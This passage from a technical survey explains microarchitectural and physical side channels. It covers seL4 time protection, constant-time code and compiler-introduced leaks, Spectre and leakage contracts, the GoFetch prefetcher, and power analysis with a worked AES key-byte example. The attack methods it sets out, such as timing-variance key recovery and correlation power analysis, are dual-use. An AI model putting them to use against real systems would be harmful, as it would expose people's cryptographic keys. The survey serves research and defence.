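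The first step is to flush all state inside the core that depends on past activity, including the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictors. Ge and colleagues found that flushing the first-level caches took 27 microseconds on an x86 processor and 45 on an Arm processor in the worst case. Flushing every cache took 0.5 and 1.2 milliseconds respectively, which would be too slow and would not help against a program running at the same time on another core. Larger caches are therefore partitioned by colour.

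Colouring the programs' memory leaves out the kernel, whose code and data also occupy the cache. Ge and colleagues demonstrated this with a sender that encoded its message in its choice of system call. The receiver checked which of its cache lines the kernel had displaced, and received 395 bits per second even though the two programs had separate colours. The remedy is to clone the kernel, so that each domain has its own copy of the kernel's code, stack and nearly all its data, stored in the domain's own colours. Cloning reduced the channel from 0.79 bits to 0.0006 bits per observation, and they considered the remaining channel closed or negligible.

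All copies of the kernel must share a few items, such as the current scheduling decision. The kernel reads all of these items at every switch, which was meant to leave them in the same cache state each time. It also blocks interrupts that belong to other domains.

Finally, the kernel pads the time a domain switch takes. Flushing a cache includes writing modified data back to main memory, so it takes longer if the previous domain wrote a lot. The next domain could infer this from when its turn begins. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed interval has passed since the timer interrupt, long enough for the slowest possible switch, before letting the next domain run.

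### What ordinary processors could not reset

Ge and colleagues found no evidence of a leak within a core on the Arm board once time protection was on. But for one part of the branch predictor, sampling error alone could account for more than 70 millibits per observation, so the test could have missed a fairly large channel. On the x86 processor, a channel of 50 millibits remained through the second-level cache, where sampling error could account for only 3.7.

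The kernel can reset only the state that the processor provides a way to clear. The x86 processor had an instruction for flushing the entire cache hierarchy but no usable one for the first-level caches alone. Ge and colleagues therefore had to push out the old contents by loading a buffer as large as the cache and jumping through a long chain of instructions. Whether this removes everything depends on how the cache chooses which line to replace, which the manufacturer does not document. Buckley and colleagues explain that mainstream x86 and Arm processors also keep information in branch predictors and prefetchers that no mechanism in the instruction set can clear. (A prefetcher predicts which data a program will need and loads them early.) An operating system cannot close a channel through such a component.

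Wistoff and colleagues therefore changed the processor by adding an instruction, fence.t, to CVA-6, an open-source RISC-V core. The instruction resets every register in the core that the instruction set does not define, and it takes at least a specified minimum time so that its duration leaks no information. According to Buckley and colleagues, fence.t eliminated all known microarchitectural timing channels on that core. It increased the silicon area by 0.4% and took no longer than flushing the first-level data cache, which time protection requires anyway.

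### A proof with a condition attached

With hardware that could be reset completely, Buckley and colleagues returned to the proof that had seemed infeasible in 2014. Their theorem requires only knowing which parts of the hardware each delay depends on and the maximum time a switch between domains can take, rather than cycle counts for individual instructions.

Buckley and colleagues left the existing model of seL4 mostly as it was and attached a second model to it. The second model contains the state that a flush resets, the cache that colouring divides, and a clock. Each step of the kernel or a program causes some sequence of reads, writes and flushes in the second model. Nobody can predict the exact sequence, so the proof covers every sequence within the set of addresses that a domain might access, which they call the touched addresses.

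Two conditions keep one domain's secrets from another. Every address touched must lie in the running domain's own part of memory, apart from a small amount of shared kernel data that needs separate treatment. The hardware's choice of the sequence of addresses may also depend only on state that the running domain could observe anyway. Otherwise a processor could reorder one domain's reads according to another domain's secret. A domain can still leave traces of its secrets inside the core and affect how long the switch takes, but the flush removes the traces and the padding hides the difference in time, so nothing the next domain can observe depends on the secret. There is therefore no need to model how a spy takes measurements, since even an exact clock would not help.

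Under the theorem, the extended system with caches and a clock satisfies confidentiality if the original system satisfies it with touched addresses included, respects the partition in all its operations, and carries out the switch correctly. Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for seL4, has checked this implication. As of 2023, nobody had proved that seL4 meets the conditions.

The set of touched addresses should also remain valid under refinement. A C program or a compiler may fix the order of accesses or use only some of the addresses, but the theorem covers every such sequence. If an implementation touched an address outside the set, the refinement proof would fail, and somebody would have to add the address to the specification and prove confidentiality again. Buckley and colleagues expected their property to carry over to the C code but had not proved it.

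Their work showed that the earlier design was flawed because reading the shared kernel data at every switch does not leave the cache in a fixed state. Without knowing the replacement policy, one cannot find a series of ordinary reads and writes that reliably does. They concluded that the remaining shared data should either be flushed with a dedicated hardware operation or be so limited that the kernel always accesses it in the same way.

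The theorem applies to a single core that runs one thread at a time. It leaves out contention for the memory bus, the state of memory controllers and all physical channels. It also requires that domains not communicate at all. This is a serious restriction in practice, because a confined service, whether Lampson's or an AI system, is useful only if it can return an answer.

### The state of the work in September 2026

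In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk at the seL4 Summit in Vancouver, Sison (2026) reported that the attempt to show that seL4 meets the conditions had run into trouble. The team originally planned for the kernel's specification to keep a running record of touched addresses. But many of the existing proofs assume that certain steps, such as reading memory, change nothing, and with this plan even a read updated the record. The specification updated the record in more than 125 places, and after some repairs, at least 685 breakages remained in the proofs about the abstract specification. There were more at the lower levels, where nobody had a full count.

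The team now uses a fixed set of addresses for each domain instead of recording accesses. They want to prove the invariant that references between kernel objects never point outside this set. A fixed set needs no updating, so this should affect the old proofs much less.

The plan has five parts, and Sison described progress on four of them. In the first, the team is still proving the invariant for the abstract specification but has otherwise connected that specification to the 2023 theorem. The second and third parts are meant to carry the result through refinement and establish it for the C code. This work builds on a student's thesis, and the invariant should guarantee that checks on the addresses used in the C code always succeed. The fourth part, an implementation of communication between domains, is also in progress and has yet to be verified. As of September 2026, seL4 has no complete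 proof of time protection, even for domains that never communicate.

Communication between domains is difficult to secure because information can flow backwards through the cache. Suppose one domain may send data to another through shared memory, but no information may flow back. When the recipient reads the data, it can displace lines from the second-level cache. The sender's later access to the shared memory is then slower, which reveals that the recipient has been reading.

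Varun Sethu compared several remedies for seL4 in a 2025 thesis, which Sison summarises. Copying the data between two separate buffers during each domain switch removes the channel, but the kernel must always allow for the slowest possible copy, which adds about 19% to 34% in overhead per page of memory. Reserving cache colours for shared memory wastes space, since typical Arm boards have only 16. Reading the shared buffer into the cache at every switch still leaks when the buffer is larger than the number of lines in a cache set, and nobody can verify this remedy without knowing the replacement policy.

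The team has therefore moved to a RISC-V platform with a last-level cache that software can divide into partitions and flush one at a time, and is now adding the padding that such a flush needs. The policies in the older seL4 proofs will also have to become more precise. Under those policies, permission to send to a domain covers everything the domain holds, but a policy for time-protected communication must allow a flow into the recipient's memory and some caches and forbid it elsewhere. A definition of time protection that Sison and others published in 2023 can express these distinctions, and the team plans to use it to verify communication between domains.

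## Constant-time code and the hardware beneath it

Time protection separates programs that share a machine. A server whose reply time depends on its secret key leaks in another way, because an attacker who receives the replies legitimately can time them. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed how to work out an entire key from these timing differences. Cryptographers responded with rules for writing code whose timing does not depend on secrets, and some have proved that their programs follow these rules.

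### Kocher's timing attack

RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used cryptographic systems, both compute *y*ˣ mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *y*ˣ by *n*. The attacker knows *y* and *n*, and the exponent *x* is the secret key. A simple program goes through the bits of *x* one at a time:

```
s = 1
for each bit of x:
    if the bit is 1:  r = (s * y) mod n
    else:             r = s
    s = (r * r) mod n
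return r
```

The multiplication by *y* happens only when the bit is 1, so the total time reveals roughly how many ones the key contains. It can also reveal more, because the time for a multiplication depends slightly on the numbers involved, and an attacker who knows *y* can predict which multiplications will be slow.

Suppose the attacker has timed the program on many values of *y* and already knows the first few bits of the key. For each *y*, they can carry out the first few rounds themselves and calculate how long the next round would take for each value of the next bit. If the key has *w* bits, the total time is

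T = *e* + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_w,

where *t*ᵢ is the time for round *i* and *e* covers everything else, including measurement error. The attacker guesses the next bit and subtracts the predicted time of that round from every measurement. A correct guess removes a real source of variation, so the variance of the remaining times falls by Var(*t*). After a wrong guess, the subtracted numbers have nothing to do with what the program did, and the variance rises by about the same amount. The attacker keeps the guess that gives the smaller variance and reuses the same measurements for the next bit. If a wrong guess slips through, all later predictions are essentially random and the variance stops falling, so the attacker can notice the error and go back.

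Kocher tested this on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, with a 120 MHz Pentium. One exponentiation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.235 milliseconds. With 250 timings, comparing variances distinguished a correct guess for one round from an incorrect one in 88.5% of trials. The number of timings needed grows only in proportion to key length.

The obvious repairs do not work well. Multiplying by *y* in every round and ignoring the result when the bit is 0 does not remove the variation in squaring times. Random delays give limited protection, because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, a delay with a standard deviation of one second raises that number from 1,000 to 10 million, which he considered too small a margin. He recommended blinding, which multiplies *y* by a secret random factor before the exponentiation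 and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker does not know the numbers in the calculation and so cannot predict how long any round will take. Kocher noted that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

He also warned that it is hard to make software run in a fixed time, because compiler optimisations, cache hits and instruction timings can all introduce unexpected variation. Each of these later caused timing leaks in code that its developers had considered safe.

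### What the hardware reveals

The main defence today is constant-time programming. Conoly and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it is a rule about the flow of data and does not mention measured time. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, illustrate it with a function that returns *x* if a secret bit is 1 and *y* if it is 0. An ordinary programmer would write a branch. A constant-time programmer turns the bit into a mask, a word that consists entirely of ones or entirely of zeros, and combines both values:

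```
mask = 0 - bit
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask)
```

The processor executes the same instructions whatever the bit is. In the terms used earlier, the code satisfies noninterference for an observer who sees a leakage trace. What goes into the trace is an assumption about hardware, and it has changed several times. *SoK* (Brumley, 2026) surveys constant-time models and describes what each one assumed and how it failed.

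Molnar and colleagues formalised the program counter model in 2004 and 2005. Its observer sees which instruction the processor executes at each step but not which data it accesses. If every instruction takes a fixed time, a fixed sequence of instructions takes a fixed total time. That assumption was reasonable for smart cards without caches, where reading any entry of a table took equally long. The model allowed AES implementations to look up table entries at positions that depend on the key. Molnar and colleagues acknowledged that the timing assumption fails on processors with caches, and cache attacks soon showed that programs satisfying the model's definition could still leak their keys. Osvik and colleagues recovered AES keys by filling the cache and checking what the victim had displaced, Percival did the same for RSA, and Bernstein attacked AES using only coarse timings and statistics.

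These attacks led to what Brumley calls the traditional model, in which the observer sees the address of every instruction and piece of data that the program accesses. Code must therefore not use a secret to decide a branch or choose a memory address. Bernstein designed Curve25519, a key-exchange method, to follow this rule, which is still what most developers mean by "constant-time".

Intel adopted a weaker rule in 2005 because hiding every address made exponentiation slow. RSA implementations usually store a table of precomputed numbers and use several bits of the key at once to select one. If a table holds eight 64-byte numbers one after another, each may fill its own cache line, and an attacker who sees which line the program used to fetch number *h* learns *h*. Intel's method puts the first eight bytes of every number in the first line, the next eight bytes of every number in the second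 line, and so on. To assemble number *h*, the program reads the eight bytes starting at position 8*h* in each line. It touches the same eight lines in the same order for every *h*.

The observer in Intel's model sees which line the program accesses but not the position within the line. At the time, no published attack could recover the position, although Percival, Bernstein, and Osvik and colleagues had all warned against relying on this. The caches of some processors consisted of banks that could each serve only one request at a time, and the position within the line determined the bank. An attacker's program on the same core could keep requesting data from one bank and detect delays caused by the victim's requests to it. CacheBleed used these delays to recover an RSA key from OpenSSL, even though OpenSSL was running the code that Intel had contributed as a defence. A later attack, PortSmash,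 could distinguish branches whose code lay within a single cache line.

Brumley found that Intel's rule rested on assumptions about the microarchitecture, with no formal validation. In the traditional model, the observer sees the program counter and the full address of each data access. Intel's model drops the last six bits of each data address, and the program counter model drops the data addresses entirely. A proof in the traditional model therefore also holds in the other two. Intel's model does not cover CacheBleed, which exploited the six bits it drops.

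### Secrets outside the cryptographic routine

Developers usually apply these models to the cryptographic calculation itself, but programs also read keys from files, check messages and report errors. Standards can make it impossible to do some of this work in constant time. Older versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, require software to strip leading zeros from a shared secret before using it. The Raccoon attack exploited the resulting timing differences and affected several libraries that shared no code, because they all followed the same standard.

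Brumley searched for a similar problem in how libraries load private keys. A private key for the elliptic curve P-384 is a number of up to 384 bits, and the file format requires exactly 48 bytes, with leading zeros where necessary. OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, both accept shorter files from which another program has stripped the zeros. Shorter keys load faster, so the loading time reveals the key's length.

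Brumley created keys of 33 different lengths and loaded each key 1,000 times. One timing revealed an average of 0.0031 bits of information about the key's length in OpenSSL and 0.61 bits in BoringSSL. Only about one random key in 256 is short enough to fit in one byte fewer. An attacker needs about 1,000 timings of OpenSSL, but only about 10 of BoringSSL, to conclude that a key is probably short. Some servers reload their key for every connection, which lets an attacker collect these timings at will.

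The practical danger is slight. Further timings make the attacker more certain about the length but reveal no more of the key. Knowing whether a random key is short gives the attacker only about 0.04 bits of information on average, and any attack that needs a short key can assume one and succeed once in 256 times. Brumley knows of no exploit. The result matters more for what it shows about models. BoringSSL aims to resist attackers on the same machine and OpenSSL's security policy excludes them, yet BoringSSL leaked more.

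BoringSSL's developers acknowledged the leak but did not change the code. They argued that nobody knows how many such keys are in use, and that their constant-time promise covers only inputs of fixed width. The leak therefore lies outside their model, and formal methods that check code against the model would not find it. Brumley tried a simple countermeasure that loads a full-length dummy key in parallel and waits for both loads to finish. It raised the number of timings needed from 10 to about 100,000, but it does not satisfy the traditional model either.

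A constant-time library can also leak secrets through the application around it. In *Robust Constant-Time Cryptography*, Kolosick, Shivakumar and colleagues consider an application with a bug that lets an attacker read its memory. Even if the library's timing reveals nothing, the attacker can read any copy of the key that the library left behind. The popular library Libsodium overwrites such copies with zeros, but a compiler may delete this step because the program never reads the zeros. Kolosick and colleagues defined a stronger property that accounts for a vulnerable application, and built a compiler that adds the protections a given application needs. These protections slowed most of the 542 implementations they tested by less than 2%.

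Side channels can leak secrets other than keys. In *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations*, Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati (2026) extracted models from the compiled WhatsApp Desktop program and assumed that the attacker also sees the addresses of instructions and data. They proved that the program's session establishment and message exchange have forward secrecy, which protects past messages if keys leak later. But they found that the program runs different code for a new contact than for an existing one. An attacker's program on the same computer can detect the difference through the instruction cache and learn whether two people have been in touch before. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, confirmed the problem. The analysis treats calls to cryptographic libraries as abstract operations, so it complements proofs about those libraries rather than replacing them.

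### From source code to binary

Source code that follows the traditional rule may break it once compiled. In *When Constant-time Source Yields Variable-time Binary*, Kaufmann, Pelletier and colleagues (2016) studied a C implementation of Curve25519 whose source contained no branches on secrets. When they built it with Microsoft's MSVC 2015 compiler, one of its multiplications used a Windows runtime library routine that branches on its operands. The timing differences were enough to recover the full private key, even remotely.

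Kaufmann and colleagues said that the implementation followed RFC 7748, the standard for Curve25519. Bernstein (2017) disagreed because the standard calls it important that the arithmetic not leak information about the integers. On his reading, compliance depends on the arithmetic the machine carries out, so clean source code is not enough. The attack did not contradict any theorem about the compiled program.

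*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which formal verification played a larger part. Kyber, which the US standards institute NIST has standardised as ML-KEM, is an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. To recover each bit of a message, its reference code doubles a secret number, adds 1664, divides by 3329 and keeps the last bit of the quotient. Division instructions take longer for some numbers than for others, but compilers usually replace division by a constant with a faster multiplication. A programmer who inspected the compiled code would typically find no division and conclude that its timing did not reveal the secret. However, the widely used compiler gcc generally keeps the division when set to produce small code, a common choice for embedded devices.

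The attacker sends messages constructed so that the secret number depends on part of the key, and measures how long decryption takes. On a Raspberry Pi 2, Bernstein and colleagues recovered the key within two to four hours in each of ten attempts. A second vulnerability comes from a similar division in a later step. To check that a message is genuine, the receiver decrypts it, encrypts the result again and compares the two ciphertexts. The time taken by the second encryption reveals whether the attacker's altered message decrypted to what the attacker expected. On a small Arm microcontroller, this attack recovered the key within four minutes, again in all ten attempts.

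Nobody had proved the reference code secure in this respect. Some of the researchers found the first vulnerability while verifying a different implementation in Rust. They translated it into F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs, and labelled every value as secret or public. The type checker rejects any division of a secret value, and it flagged this one immediately. It worked as designed but missed the second because the researchers' specification mistakenly labelled ciphertexts as public. That label is correct for a ciphertext that someone has sent, but the one the receiver computes for the comparison must stay secret. Once they corrected the label, the checker flagged this division too.

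The guarantee from F* covers only source code. Schneider and colleagues tested what happens after compilation in eight cryptographic libraries, using many versions of two compilers and six types of processor, 44,604 combinations in all. They ran each one in an emulator with different keys and compared the sequences of branches and memory accesses. Compilers had introduced dependence on secrets in several respected libraries. One was HACL*, which has machine-checked proofs that its C code is constant-time. Those proofs were correct but did not cover compilation, where the leak arose. Typically, a compiler had recognised that some arithmetic amounted to a choice between two values, as with the mask above, and replaced it with a branch.

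These tests count dependences on secrets but do not show that an attacker could exploit them. They also miss dependences that appear only on untested inputs, and Schneider and colleagues did not look for variable-time instructions such as division. Even so, *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* reports 1,063 violations in 53 of the 76 algorithms it examined.

One response is to turn off the optimisations responsible. *Fun with flags* (2025) reports experiments in which disabling a few of them removed every leak that a compiler had introduced into constant-time source, with little loss of speed. This is practical for existing compilers, but a new version can add new optimisations. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, recently added annotations that preserve some constant-time code, though programmers have to insert them. Another option is to check the binary. Bernstein and colleagues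 extended Valgrind, a tool that follows data through a running program, to warn when a secret reaches a division. It detects all the divisions behind KyberSlash, but only in the binaries and along the paths that someone runs. Brumley notes that the same kind of mistake reappeared in 2026 in a Rust implementation of ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Only a proof about the compiler, such as those for Jasmin and CompCert, covers every program and input.

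Such a proof still assumes that the listed events determine the timing. This is false on some older Arm processors, where a multiplication takes two to five cycles depending on how many leading zero bytes an operand has.

### Spectre

The failures so far concern how long a program's instructions take, or which instructions the compiler has chosen. In January 2018, researchers published the Spectre attacks, which exploit instructions that the program, according to its semantics, never executes. Consider this fragment:

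```
if i < length:
    v = A[i]
    w = B[64 * v]
```

The attacker chooses *i*, and the test is meant to prevent reads beyond the end of array A. If *i* is too large, the program does nothing. Its leakage trace then contains only the failed test, which is the same for every secret, so a proof in the traditional model succeeds.

If a modern processor has to fetch `length` from main memory, it predicts the result of the test from past behaviour and carries on without waiting. An attacker can make it predict that the test will succeed by first supplying many valid values of *i*. When the attacker then supplies an *i* that is out of range, the processor reads a byte beyond the array, perhaps part of a key, and uses it as a position in B. The processor discards *v* and *w* when the test fails, but the line it loaded from B stays in the cache. The attacker identifies that line by timing memory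 accesses, and so learns the byte.

Adding a clock and a cache to the program's semantics would not reveal this leak, because the two loads do not occur in any run that the semantics describes. The model also has to include the steps that the processor takes after a wrong prediction. Nasrabadi and colleagues do this by adding "shadow" observations for instructions on the wrongly predicted path.

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Spectector*, turned this idea into a definition called speculative noninterference. Write seq(*l*, *h*) for the leakage trace of the ordinary run with public input *l* and secret *h*, and spec(*l*, *h*) for the trace that also includes wrongly predicted paths. A program satisfies speculative noninterference if, for all *l*, *h* and *h′*,

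seq(*l*, *h*) = seq(*l*, *h′*) implies spec(*l*, *h*) = spec(*l*, *h′*).

This condition requires that speculation reveal nothing that the ordinary run does not. A program that leaks its key in the ordinary run may still satisfy the condition, so the condition supplements the constant-time rule. A program that satisfies both has the same speculative trace for every secret. The fragment above fails the condition because its ordinary traces are equal but its speculative traces contain different positions in B.

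Predictors differ between processors, and their designs are mostly secret. The tool Spectector therefore assumes the worst case, in which the processor mispredicts every branch, follows the wrong path for a limited number of steps and then returns to the correct one. A program that leaks nothing under this assumption leaks nothing with any predictor of the kind modeled. Guarnieri and colleagues ran the tool on short test programs and found leaks that remained after major compilers had added protections against Spectre. The guarantee covers only mispredicted branches. Other variants of Spectre exploit predictions about return addresses or about whether a load depends on an earlier store, and each needs its own addition to the semantics.

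### Contracts between hardware and software

Programmers cannot study every processor their code may run on, and manufacturers cannot examine every program, so Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues proposed in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021) that the two sides agree on a leakage contract. The contract assigns to each program *p* and starting state σ a trace C(*p*, σ), which lists everything that the processor may reveal. It serves as a leakage model, but someone must also show that the hardware obeys it.

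Let H(*p*, σ) be what an attacker can actually observe on a particular processor, for example the successive contents of the cache. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program *p* and all states σ and σ′,

C(*p*, σ) = C(*p*, σ′) implies H(*p*, σ) = H(*p*, σ′).

The hardware designer has to prove this half for all programs. The programmer has to prove, for one program, that C(*p*, σ) is the same for any two states that differ only in secrets. Together, the two proofs imply that the attacker sees the same thing whatever the secret is. Neither side needs to know the other's design.

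A contract that lets the processor leak more information makes it easier to build a fast processor that complies, but leaves the programmer more to prove.

| What the contract allows the processor to reveal | What the programmer has to prove | Processors that can comply |
|---|---|---|
| Branches and addresses in the ordinary run | The code is constant-time | Simple processors without speculation |
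| The same, plus those on mispredicted paths | The code is constant-time even under speculation | Processors that speculate freely after branches |
| Branches, addresses and all loaded values in the ordinary run | The program never loads a secret in the ordinary run | Processors that speculate but keep speculatively loaded data from affecting the cache |

The last contract is little use for cryptography, which has to load its keys. It suits a web browser that runs untrusted code in a sandbox and only needs to keep that code from reading anything outside it.

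Guarnieri and colleagues proved their results for simplified models of processors. Commercial processors are too complex for such proofs, and their designs are not public, but outsiders can still test them. Revizor, a tool that Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues presented in 2022, generates random programs and inputs. It computes the contract trace of each input with a simulator, runs the program on the real chip and records which cache lines change. If two inputs have the same contract trace but change different cache lines, the processor has violated the contract. On Intel processors, Revizor rediscovered several known vulnerabilities and found new variants of Spectre. Finding no violation shows only that the tests did not trigger one, and the measurements would not detect a leak through a component other than the cache.

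Proof is possible for hardware with a public design. Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2023) proved that three small open-source RISC-V processors satisfy contracts of this kind. They worked from the circuit descriptions, which give the value of every register in each clock cycle. These processors are far simpler than those in a laptop.

### A prefetcher that treats data as addresses

The traditional model allows a program to load, store and add secret values, as long as it does not use them as addresses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *GoFetch* that some Apple processors treat data as addresses even when the program does not. An ordinary prefetcher predicts only from the addresses a program has used. The prefetcher in these processors also checks the data that arrive in the cache, and if a value resembles a memory address, it loads whatever is stored there. This speeds up programs that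 follow long chains of pointers.

To exploit the prefetcher, an attacker sends the victim an input constructed so that some intermediate result looks like an address only if a guess about part of the key is right. If the guess is right, the prefetcher loads the corresponding cache line, and the attacker's own program on the same machine can detect the load through the cache. The attacker then moves on to the next part of the key. Chen and colleagues recovered keys from four constant-time implementations, including Kyber and OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman.

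The processor violates the contract that constant-time programmers rely on. A contract it satisfies would have to list the values that pass through the cache, and hardly any cryptographic code could meet that contract without hiding those values. Blinding, which Kocher proposed in 1996, can hide them but requires extra computation. The alternative is to turn the prefetcher off. Apple's M3 does so when a program selects the processor's data-independent timing mode, but on the M1 and M2 this mode leaves the prefetcher on.

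The instruction set does not specify this prefetcher, so Chen and colleagues could find it only by experiment. Other effects may remain undiscovered, and some known effects arise outside the microarchitecture. In the Hertzbleed attack, for example, secret data change a processor's power consumption and therefore its clock speed.

### Proofs down to machine code and circuits

The machine-code theorem of Conoly and colleagues applies at the level just above these effects. They combined it with proofs of several cryptographic routines, so users have to trust only the description of what each machine instruction does and leaks, not the source language or the compiler. This rules out the changes that compilers made in HACL*. One of the routines is Kyber's message decoding step, where the first KyberSlash division occurred. Its proof took less than a working week, and most of the others took less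 than a day. The constant-time part of each proof took about a tenth as much work as proving memory safety.

Earlier work on Bedrock2 had connected programs to the design of a simple processor, but Conoly and colleagues left extending those processor proofs to cover leakage as future work. Their model also excludes speculative execution and covers only programs that finish. For a server meant to run forever, someone would have to apply the theorem to each pass through its main loop.

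A proof that includes the processor's circuit needs no leakage contract. Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022) took this approach with Knox, a framework for verifying hardware security modules, which are small devices that hold keys and perform a few operations with them. The specification describes a device only in terms of requests and answers. The implementation is a circuit and the software it runs, and the attacker can set the circuit's input wires and read its output wires in every clock cycle.

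The proof has to show that the wires reveal nothing beyond the answers in the specification. The developers supply an emulator, a program that imitates the device without access to its secrets. The emulator can only make requests to the specification, as any user could. If its output wires match those of the real device in every cycle, whatever the attacker does, then the attacker could have produced the same output without the device and has learned nothing extra from it. For a device that checks a PIN, for example, the emulator can request a check of a guess, but the result doesn't include how many digits match. If the real device stopped comparing at the first wrong digit, it would answer some guesses sooner than others, and no emulator could reproduce that timing.

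This applies the same idea, predicting a leakage trace from public information, to every clock cycle of the circuit. Nobody has to list which instructions leak, because if the processor contained a slow division or a prefetcher that affected the output wires, it would be part of the circuit and the proof would have to account for it.

Athalye and colleagues verified three simple devices with Knox. The largest, which generates one-time passwords, has a circuit of 2,950 lines of Verilog, a hardware description language. Reasoning about an entire program one clock cycle at a time becomes impractical for longer calculations, so Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2024) split the proof into steps in their next framework, Parfait. The steps run from the specification through the C code and machine code to the circuit, and each uses a form of refinement that preserves secrecy as well as correct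 behaviour. One of the devices they verified this way signs certificates and has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog. The proof shows that its digital outputs reveal nothing beyond what a specification of about 40 lines permits.

These devices run a single application on a small processor, and the proof requires the complete circuit design. Most cryptographic software runs on machines that have larger processors, run many applications, and whose complete circuit designs are unavailable. The proofs also assume that the factory built the circuit correctly and that nobody disturbs it while it runs. Both frameworks model each wire as carrying a 0 or a 1 in every clock cycle. A real wire draws current when it switches between them, and an attacker with a probe on the power supply can measure that current even if every output wire behaves exactly as the emulator predicts.

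## Power, electromagnetic and acoustic attacks

A probe on a chip's power supply picks up the current that the chip's circuits draw as they switch. Changing a wire from 0 to 1 requires charging it, and a little extra current flows through each gate while it switches. The chip's power consumption at any moment therefore depends on how many wires are changing, which depends on the data. For example, *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) notes that more transistors may switch when a processor adds the hexadecimal numbers A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00.

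Moving charge also radiates, so the same variations appear in the electromagnetic field around the chip. They can also become audible. A voltage regulator keeps the processor's supply steady as the current changes, and the regulator's coils and capacitors vibrate slightly in the process. Some laptops therefore give off a faint whine that changes with what they are computing.

### Reading a power trace

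Measuring the current takes little equipment. The attacker puts a small resistor, of perhaps 50 ohms, into the power line and divides the voltage across it by the resistance. In 1999, a device that took 20 million samples per second and sent them to a PC cost less than $400, according to Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's *Differential Power Analysis*. The series of measurements from one run is called a trace.

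Sometimes a single power trace is enough to recover a key. Kocher's timing attack exploited a program that squares a number for every bit of the key and multiplies only when the bit is 1. Kocher and colleagues published a trace in 2011 in which squarings show up as low bumps and multiplications as higher ones, so the key can be read from left to right. They call this simple power analysis.

Code that never branches on a secret removes this pattern, but equal running times do not guarantee equal traces. Kocher and colleagues also recorded a routine that took exactly the same time for two inputs but produced visibly different traces.

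### Differential power analysis on one key byte

The differences are usually much smaller than the noise. In June 1998, Kocher (1998) announced a set of statistical attacks for such cases, and reported that every smart card he and his colleagues had tried was vulnerable. The 1999 paper explained the main one, differential power analysis, using DES, the standard cipher of the time. The attacker guesses part of the key and uses the guess to predict one intermediate bit that the chip computes. They sort the traces into two groups by this prediction and subtract one group's average from the other's. If the guess is right, the difference has spikes when the chip handles that bit, whereas a wrong guess makes the sorting close to random, so the difference is nearly flat.

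Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004), predict the value of a whole machine word instead of a single bit. Their version is easiest to follow on AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES-128 has a key of 16 bytes and encrypts 16 bytes at a time. It begins by combining each plaintext byte *x* with one key byte *k* by exclusive or, an operation that gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. It then looks up the result in a fixed public table S:

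*v* = S[*x* ⊕ *k*].

The attacker knows *x* and S but not *k*. They record a trace of the chip's current during each of many encryptions with different plaintexts, then try all 256 possible values of *k*. For each guess, they compute *v* for every trace and count the 1 bits in *v*. They use this count to predict how much current the chip drew relative to the other traces. The correlation between the counts and the measured currents is close to 1 if the two rise and fall together, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

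In the table, the table lookups are those of real AES but the currents are invented. The correct key byte is 0.

| Plaintext byte *x* | Measured current | 1 bits in *v* if *k* = 0 | 1 bits in *v* if *k* = 1 | 1 bits in *v* if *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 41 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 39 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 77 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Correlation with the current | | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

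The correct guess has the highest correlation, but *k* = 1 comes close by chance because four measurements are far too few. With more traces, the correlation for a wrong guess usually falls towards 0, since S scrambles its input and a wrong *k* therefore gives values almost unrelated to those in the chip. The attacker does not know when the chip handles *v*, so they repeat the calculation for every moment in the traces and keep the guess that produces the highest peak.

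Some wrong key guesses remain correlated with the measurements no matter how many traces the attacker collects. Brier and colleagues give an example from DES in which a wrong guess predicts one particular bit correctly for 56 of 64 inputs. When the attacker predicts only one bit, such guesses can produce "ghost peaks" higher than the peak for the correct guess. Predicting the whole word reduces the problem because it accounts for the other bits the chip handles at the same moment.

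Counting 1 bits is itself a model of the hardware. Brier and colleagues argue that current mainly depends on how many bits flip, so the prediction should count the positions in which *v* differs from whatever the same wires carried before. The plain count of 1 bits is the special case in which the wires were previously all 0. They write the measured power as

W = *a* H(*v* ⊕ R) + *b*,

where R is the previous value, H counts the 1 bits, *a* is the power per flipped bit and *b* collects everything else, including noise. If R is constant but unknown, the attacker can search for it as well. The model assumes that every bit costs the same to flip, which is only roughly true, but it gave correlations of 60% to more than 90% on many chips.

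### Sixteen small searches

Trying every AES-128 key would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The power attack needs 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, because the attacker can test each of the key's 16 bytes separately.

Somebody who sees only plaintexts and ciphertexts cannot test guesses for one key byte at a time. AES repeats its steps ten times and mixes the bytes together as it goes, so every byte of the output depends on every byte of the key. A guess that is right in fifteen bytes and wrong in one gives a ciphertext that looks completely wrong. But near the beginning, the intermediate value *v* depends on a single key byte, and the current reveals something about *v* before the mixing hides it. The attacker can use the same traces for all sixteen bytes, looking for a different correlation each time.

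### How many traces an attack needs

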